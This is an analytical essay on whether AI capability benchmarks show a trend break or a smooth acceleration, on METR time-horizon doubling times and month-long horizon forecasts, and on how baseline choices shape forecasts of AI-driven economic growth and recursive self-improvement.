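That steadiness counts against smooth acceleration, which Epoch AI did not test when it searched for the break. If the growth rate had been rising by a constant percentage every year, with averages of 8.3 and 15.5 points in the two periods, growth since September 2024 should have averaged about 19 points a year. It actually averaged 14, which fits a one-time change much better.

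### Eight curves scored on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more curves on four measures. One is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth is a straight line.

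| Measure | What it covers | First forecasts use data up to | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Separate lines |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Combined math index | Five sources of maths results | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing code with few attempts and no tools | January 2025 | One straight line |

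The eight candidates were

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one break
- five accelerating curves, from one that bends very gently to a hyperbola.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early models and scored the curve's forecasts for the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

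Across the first three measures, the separate lines forecast best. They show reasoning models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

Six months is too short to tell these curves apart. At a steady 15 points a year, the ECI would rise by 7.5 points in six months. If that rate also grew by 36 percent a year, roughly what the smooth acceleration above requires, the ECI would rise by 8.1 points. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score, such as GPT-5.2's estimated 152, which has an interval from 149 to 157. After three years, however, the gain would be 45 points at the steady rate and 74 with acceleration.

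The separate lines also use information that a forecaster would not have had in time. At the start of 2024, nobody could have fitted a line for reasoning models, because there were none. The result is therefore better evidence about what happened than about how well anyone could have predicted it.

WeirdML shows no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the results go back only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

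### Why training compute doesn't explain the break

Training compute grew steadily through 2024, so the faster rise in capability after April 2024 must have come mostly from other factors. Ho and colleagues estimate that in three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add roughly 0.27 units a year. The highest capability score on the same scale rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward.

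That leaves 0.08 units a year from other sources before the break and 0.42 after it. The ratio between these figures is imprecise, because the effect of compute varies from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. But even the lowest value, 0.12, implies that progress from other sources roughly tripled, while the overall growth rate doubled.

Within a few months, according to Epoch AI, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. They also began to use more computing power for each answer, which measures of training compute don't include. If this extra computing caused part of the break, that part can continue only while users are willing to pay for the computing.

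### How soon an acceleration would show

If AI begins to speed up AI research, a capability index might reveal it early. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. Their method fits two lines with a break between them and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. With realistic noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months.

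Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Detection took about four times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the realistic level. An acceleration was detected 27 percent faster when it affected all models than when it affected only a quarter of them. A fourfold or eightfold speedup in progress was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration, and in more than half under the worst conditions. If there were a one in ten chance that progress had doubled in speed, an alarm would be right only 23 percent of the time, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

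On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. That is just below the threshold, so the method would not have raised an alarm about the clearest acceleration in the record.

### METR's doubling times

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, or estimates how long the tasks would take them. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. If the curve falls to 50 percent at two hours, the model has a two-hour horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this means two hours of work for a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and an expert who already knows the project would be faster.

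The measured growth rate depends on where the trend starts and which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times for both sets.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
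| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |

(METR did not test models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the last row combines old and new estimates.)

Doubling times are shorter for later starting dates, so growth was faster recently, but a break and a smooth acceleration would both produce this pattern. Epoch AI looked for a single break in the older data and found one in October 2024, when the logarithm of the horizon began growing 40 percent faster, a much smaller change than the one in the ECI.

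Changing the tasks made progress look faster even for the same models. On the old tasks, the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 had horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 188 days between their releases. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

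### When models might reach a month-long horizon

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, to which METR gave a horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings more. Multiplying 3.8 by each doubling time gives the wait:

- 11 months at the rate since 2024, or January 2027
- 16 months at the rate since 2023, or June 2027
- 25 months at the rate since 2019, or early 2028.

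The starting point is as uncertain as the growth rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the fastest rate, a model that started at 66 hours would reach 167 hours in about 4 months, while one that started at 5 hours would take about 15 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

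The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. For METR to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, the model has to fail enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A 167-hour horizon is about ten times that limit, so the tasks used for the three forecasts can't show which one is right.

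METR released harder tasks in November 2026, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, horizons would reach 167 hours about 14 months after Opus 4.6.

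GPT-6 Astra also allows a rough check on the earlier trends. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. A rise from 12 to 40 hours in that time means the horizon doubled about every four months, a little faster than the trend since 2023 and clearly slower than the trend since 2024. But the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks has already changed the measured growth rate once.

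Other later figures are close to the January ones. The writer Dror Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, from a METR results file that includes models up to April 2026. Estimates of the long-run and post-2023 rates have therefore changed little, and the main disagreement is over how much weight to give the fast growth since 2024.

### Could the bend come from the scale?

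Nobody knows whether going from 120 to 130 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues had to set the scale's zero and unit by convention. Those two choices can't create a bend in a trend, because shifting or stretching the whole axis leaves a straight line straight. But stretching only part of the axis can create one, and the size of each step depends on which benchmarks go into the index and on the assumed S-curve.

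Suppose, for instance, that each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of 5 ECI points below a score of 130 and 10 points above it. If the horizon doubled 1.6 times a year throughout, the ECI would rise by 8 points a year until it reached 130 and by 16 points a year afterward. Epoch AI found almost exactly this break, and the record score passed 130 in the spring of 2024.

Whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" also depends on the scale. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five ECI points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Linear growth of 14 ECI points a year is then exponential growth in that horizon, at about sevenfold a year.

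Those who think the break is real reply that it appears in several measures. Time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work, began growing faster in the same year as the ECI. So did the maths index, which uses its own set of questions. If the acceleration were only an artifact of the scales, all three would have had to stretch at the same point by coincidence.

This reply is weaker than it sounds because the three measures overlap. All of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because software can check the answers. Ho and colleagues' capability scores also predict the logarithm of METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85). Together, the measures show a change, but mostly in programming and mathematics.

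Non-reasoning models provide a better test. If the scale stretched above 130, every model that passed 130 should seem to improve faster. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 both scored about 137 in 2025, yet the best non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year since September 2024. The acceleration followed a type of model rather than a region of the scale, which makes a stretched axis an unlikely explanation for most of it. (Companies also moved their effort to reasoning models, so slower work on the others could have hidden some stretching.)

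It is unclear whether the acceleration extends to work that is harder to check. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed for them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such work, but a single round of tests can't show how fast they are improving at it.

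Naam argues that the published trends also overstate progress on real work. Using internal company data, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of this 80 percent horizon based on the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would only delay the trend, by about 15 months at METR's fastest rate or 33 months at its slowest. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the published trends imply. If that continued, the benchmark trend would be a poor baseline for forecasting useful work. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give models harder tasks as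 the models improve.

### A possible second acceleration

The steady 14 points a year describes models that companies have released. Between August and October 2026, METR also examined unreleased models and internal data at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that progress there had sped up. Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

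METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Both could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without making its training compute grow faster.

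The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 30 percent higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

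Naam adds that much of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with its competitors. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 12.5 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, so 1.9 times that rate would be about 24. In October 2025, Anthropic was about 4 points behind the leader, so to catch up in a year while the record rose by 14 points, it had to gain 18. If the two indexes use similar scales, catching up could therefore explain roughly half of the extra growth.

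The rest depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

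If the acceleration is real and Anthropic releases these models, the public record should rise faster too. Growth of 24 points a year would put the ECI about 5 points above its current trend after six months and 10 points above after a year. One model's score can easily be off by 3 or 4 points, so it would take several releases over most of a year to tell a new trend from another jump.

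## How the baseline changes forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

If output grows 2 percent a year, roughly the American average since 1870, it will be 1.64 times today's level after 25 years. The table compares this baseline with three possible effects of AI.

| Path | Output after 25 years (today = 1) | Years ahead of the 2 percent path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent throughout | 1.64 | 0 |
| 2 percent, plus a one-time gain of 10 percent | 1.80 | 5 |
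| 3 percent throughout | 2.09 | 12 |
| 2 percent for ten years, then 30 percent for fifteen | 62 | 184 |

The one-time gain is a jump, and the rise to 3 percent is a trend break. The last path could be a new growth regime or the steep end of an accelerating curve. Its final output depends heavily on when the 30 percent growth starts. If it starts five years later, output reaches 19 instead of 62. If it starts only in the final year, output reaches 2.09, the same as with 3 percent growth throughout.

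Forecasters can also agree about future output and still disagree about AI's effect on it. If output in 25 years is 1.80 times today's, AI's apparent effect is the gap between that figure and each forecaster's baseline.

| Baseline without AI | Output it predicts | AI's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent growth, because older sources of growth fade | 1.28 | +41% |
| 2 percent growth | 1.64 | +10% |
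| Accelerating growth, starting at 2 percent (B = 0.55) | 1.78 | +1% |

The accelerating baseline uses Roodman's value of B for world output, so it is only an illustration. The 1 percent in its row doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because the 1.78 may already include that effect.

### Counting the same growth twice

A forecaster who adds AI's whole contribution to the 2 percent trend may also count some growth twice. The amount counted twice depends on how much of the trend came from the kind of change that AI will bring.

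Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure this for automation. They treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A firm hands a task to machines once they cost no more than people, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people at the task. They estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more. At 3 points a year, a machine that starts level with a person is about twice as productive at the task 25 years later.

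Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In American private business, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They warn that their numbers may change. In a talk a month earlier, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of past economic growth to automation. The difference may be partly because total factor productivity is only one part of economic growth.

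Take the lower figure, so that automation supplied 1 of the 2 percentage points. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to contribute 1 point a year through automation. There are three ways to use that estimate:

- If AI comes on top of everything that drove growth before, growth rises to 3 percent.
- If AI replaces earlier kinds of automation that have run their course, growth stays at 2 percent.
- If earlier kinds continue at half their old pace, growth is 2.5 percent.

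Someone who assumes 3 percent annual growth when the actual rate is 2 percent will overestimate output after 25 years by 28 percent. At 2 percent, a chart of American growth would show nothing unusual, but AI would still matter a great deal because it would be supplying half of that growth. Without AI, growth would be 1 percent, and output after 25 years would be 1.28 times its starting level instead of 1.64.

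### A small addition to steady growth

The lowest forecasts add a modest gain to an otherwise unchanged trend. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise growth in total factor productivity by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, these estimates imply total gains of less than 1 percent and about 7 percent, respectively. If the boost then ended, output after 25 years would be at most 1.66 times its starting level under the first estimate and about 1.76 times under the second, not counting any extra investment the gain attracts.

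Executives expect something in the same range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 of them. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

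Small estimates like these are reasonable for a technology that does a limited set of tasks more cheaply. The objection is that the set of tasks AI can do keeps growing. Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's figures date from 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and cover only ten years. They are of little use for estimating the effects of AI that can do most office work or most research. The executives were predicting what they would do with AI in the near future, and a firm that has hardly used it has little experience on which to base a prediction.

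### One year, two baselines

Economists disagree about whether American productivity growth has picked up, partly because they use different baselines. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He pointed to revised figures showing that employers added only 181,000 jobs that year while output grew at a healthy pace. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, puts growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent and compares it with a long-run average of about 2 percent.

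The table shows the apparent speed-up, in percentage points, for each combination of estimate and baseline.

| | Last decade's average (1.4%) | Long-run average (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson's estimate (2.7%) | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| The Economist's estimate (1.9%) | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The two conclusions are 1.4 points apart, and the baseline accounts for 0.6 points of that gap. A forecaster who thinks the slowdown of the mid-2000s was permanent should use the lower average, and one who thinks it was a fluctuation around the trend should use the higher one. Growth in a single year often differs from its average by a point or two, so even Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent is weak evidence of a new trend. According to The Nightly's article, output has grown at least two points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

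Building AI can raise output before anyone becomes more productive by using it. Jason Furman of Harvard, whom the same article cites, estimates that roughly 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment. Other economists think the contribution was minimal. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, explains that much of the dispute concerns imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of that buys foreign chips, only $40 adds to American output. Construction would also stop adding to growth if spending on it levelled off, even at a high level, so a forecaster shouldn't extend this growth as if it came from higher productivity.

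### How slow tasks hold back the rest

The strongest argument for modest forecasts holds even if AI is powerful. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

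Economists describe how far one task can make up for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". With σ = 0.5, the formula that Jones and Tonetti use becomes

output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

where Y₁ is the output of the first task, Y₂ that of the second, and so on. Ten tasks with an output of 10 each give a total of 1. If machines make five of the ten unlimited, total output only doubles. Nine unlimited tasks raise it tenfold.

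The same formula shows how much AI would have to do to produce the explosive path at the start of this section. That path reaches an output of 62, which is 38 times the steady path's 1.64. Automation alone would produce this increase only if machines had unlimited output in about 97 percent of tasks, assuming that all tasks matter equally. Doubling output would require unlimited output in only half of tasks. So people who agree about what AI can do today can differ tenfold in their forecasts of output if some expect AI to eventually do 90 percent of tasks and others expect 99 percent.

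In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Assuming growth rises evenly from 2 percent, output after 25 years would be about 1.69 times its starting level, 3 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. If the whole economy instead comes to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that limit output.

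The model's results have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier draft, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Because the explosion can shift by decades when the inputs change, the model is better evidence that weak links slow growth than it is for any particular date.

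Critics mostly accept the mechanism and dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that even Jones's fastest scenario reaches only 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. History is of little help here because past machines did some tasks superbly but left others to people, while AI with capable robots might be able to do all of them. Firms may also redesign their work so that a slow task is no longer necessary.

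Jones doesn't rule out a large acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated first, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist (2026) states the practical conclusion in its title, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*. Over that period, the weak-link forecast is nearly the same as the steady baseline, though the two may differ greatly later in the century.

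### When output pays for more workers

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI restores Kremer's feedback, with a workforce that depends on investment rather than births.

A simple calculation shows what this could do. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is proportional to the number of machines. Then

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

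If a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, 30 percent of output goes into new machines, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. It would grow by 30 percent a year if each dollar's worth of machines produced a dollar of output and 35 percent of output went into new machines. Technology that makes machines cheaper or more productive raises the growth rate itself. In today's economy, by contrast, adding machines without workers to run them brings smaller and smaller gains.

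Davidson's colleague Cotra had estimated about a 50 percent chance that, by 2050, there would be AI that drives world growth to 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson examined whether economic history gave strong reasons to dismiss such forecasts. Jones and Tonetti list several later works that raise the possibility of such rapid growth when AI automates both production and research, including Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and a 2025 model by Epoch AI.

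The main objection is again that weak links could limit growth. The calculation above assumes that machines do everything, including building and repairing other machines. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, output could grow quickly for a while but would then be limited by how much work people can do. Energy, materials and land could also limit output. The theory is good at explaining why growth might explode after full automation, but much less informative about when full automation will come or how the economy behaves when it is 90 percent complete.

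Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate growth from corporate spending by calculating how much growth would justify what technology companies are investing. They get expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, which would multiply output by 5.4 in 25 years. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the five largest spenders made roughly $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the paper puts the 2027 figure at $1.09 trillion, or about 19 percent of American private fixed investment.

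This is evidence about what companies believe, and companies have overbuilt before. The model also assumes an economy without frictions, in which investment responds at once to a productivity boom. The 7 percent estimate is an average over very different outcomes. It is consistent with even odds that growth stays steady at 2 percent or rises to 12 percent. After 25 years, output would be 1.64 times its starting level in the first case and 17 times in the second.

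### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Explosive growth through automation should leave traces in economic data while it is building up. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set out to find them. By "singularity" he meant the point at which improvements in information technology and AI start to cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists his six signs:

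- capital can easily replace labour, meaning that σ between them is above 1
- productivity growth is rising
- owners of capital receive a rising share of income
- capital is growing faster than output
- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- more and more productivity growth escapes the standard accounts.

The first sign matters most because it determines what happens when machines get cheaper. If the price of machines halves relative to wages and σ is 2, firms buy four times as many machines per worker, and spending on machines doubles relative to spending on labour. If the price keeps halving, machines eventually account for almost all of this spending. If σ is 0.5, each halving leads firms to buy only 41 percent more machines per worker, and relative spending on machines falls by 29 percent. Machines become abundant, and labour limits growth. The weak-link argument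 likewise assumes an elasticity below 1 between tasks, so evidence that σ had risen above 1 would weaken it directly.

Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing when he ran the tests.

The Stanford researchers now update twelve indicators every month. Five cover three of Nordhaus's signs, and the other seven are additions. The researchers leave out substitution and unmeasured productivity because both are hard to measure in time. They also leave out the ratio of capital to output because they think it could move either way. The ratio might rise if capital piled up before it raised output much, but in an economy that ran on machines, it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more. In July 2026 the researchers found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

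| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

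The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral, so Nordhaus's main conclusion still holds. The two strong ratings depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The researchers fit a trend to the data up to 2019 but compare later values with the trend's 2010 level, assuming no further rise. They do this deliberately because they count the persistence of an old trend as evidence. Suppose a share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year before 2010 and continued at that pace. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above the flat baseline but exactly on the extended trend. The researchers describe both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend, so neither shows that anything changed when AI arrived.

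Other data on income shares are consistent with this. Haver Analytics reports that labour's share of income in American private business fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. It also reports that the further fall many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

The mild ratings also deserve some caution. An indicator gets one if it is above the 80th percentile of the researchers' simulations, so two or three of the twelve would usually pass even with no real change. Six passed, but the indicators overlap, and the flat baseline makes it easier for some of them to pass. In an earlier edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral.

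A deeper objection is that these tests may give little warning, since a fast-growing automated sector barely affects national totals while it is small. Passing the tests would be good evidence that a new regime had begun, but failing them would mostly just rule out one that began several years ago.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A faster feedback loop could run inside the AI industry, where better AI helps researchers build better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from a slight boost to AI research to its complete automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if the number of human researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stay the same.

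Complete automation wouldn't guarantee that, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Nor is complete automation necessary. What matters is whether a gain in capability comes back at least as large after one trip around the loop:

1. A model that is one point better on the ECI raises effective research effort by some percentage, x.
2. More effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given capability takes) have both roughly tripled each year. On that basis, x percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about x percent more efficient.
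3. Better algorithms raise capability. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 ECI points, so a small improvement of x percent adds about 0.065 × x points.

A one-point gain in a model's score leads to at least one further point only if it makes AI research at least about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

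Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the change since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude has since gained 16 ECI points, and Anthropic staff more recently reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9 percent a point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

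A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent, each point of improvement produces about 0.56 points more, which produce another 0.32, and so on, so an outside improvement worth 1 point adds about 2.3 in total. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic therefore doesn't by itself imply a self-sustaining acceleration. Progress from a loop below the threshold would slow again if the outside inputs stopped growing.

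The estimate of 9 percent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, while research also needs computing for experiments. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the recent figure would be about 19 percent a point, above the threshold.

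The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year that covers all stages of training. If research effort still triples each year, the newer estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of these researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Because the answer changes so easily with these estimates, it is fairer to say that such an acceleration hasn't been shown than that it isn't happening.

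Crossing the threshold might also produce only a spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them. If the total computation is the sum of what each process uses, even unlimited progress on one doesn't reduce the computation the other needs, much as a slow task holds back an economy. Some improvements also have low limits. Software that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

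Even a lasting acceleration in AI research may not quickly speed up growth in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at easily checked work, such as software and algorithm design, and remain mediocre at messier work. In that case the ECI could climb steeply while economic growth stayed near 2 percent. Progress in the narrow capabilities could also improve the broad ones, for example if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

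Their calculation leaves out one more source of feedback. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop makes the total feedback stronger than 0.56, but data centres take time to build, and local opposition can block them. It helped cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Observations that would change the baseline

Confirming a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent could take decades with national output data alone, so forecasters need other evidence that distinguishes between the baselines sooner.

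- *Growth without AI.* If industries that hardly use AI slow down while heavy users keep the average at 2 percent, AI is sustaining the trend rather than adding to it. The right baseline without AI is then lower than 2 percent, and AI's effect is correspondingly larger.
- *Spending as prices fall.* If AI gets cheaper and its share of total spending shrinks, it is behaving like earlier computers, and weak links should keep growth modest. A share that keeps rising as prices fall suggests that AI is replacing other inputs. The comparison has to leave out spending that only anticipates future demand.
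- *The remaining human tasks.* Jones's slow forecast depends on a stubborn group of tasks that only people can do. It would lose force if that group shrank quickly in ordinary firms as well as in benchmarks, and if labour's share of income began to fall again.
- *Research gains per model.* An AI company could randomly assign an older or a newer model to its research teams. Gains in total research output of well over 15 percent per ECI point, repeated across several models, would favour self-sustaining acceleration. Surveys asking people how much faster they feel can't establish this.
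- *Progress when computing stops growing.* If a chip shortage or a spending cut held compute constant and capabilities still improved at an increasing rate, the feedback would be sustaining itself. If progress faded, growth in computing had been doing most of the work.
- *Real interest rates.* People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. A large, lasting rise would show that investors were moving away from the steady baseline. Government borrowing can raise rates too, so this is better as supporting evidence.
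- *A year of very fast growth.* Yearly growth in a rich economy typically strays about 2 points from its average. One year at 10 percent that wasn't a rebound from a recession would be four times that far from the 2 percent trend, and two in a row would make steady growth very hard to defend.
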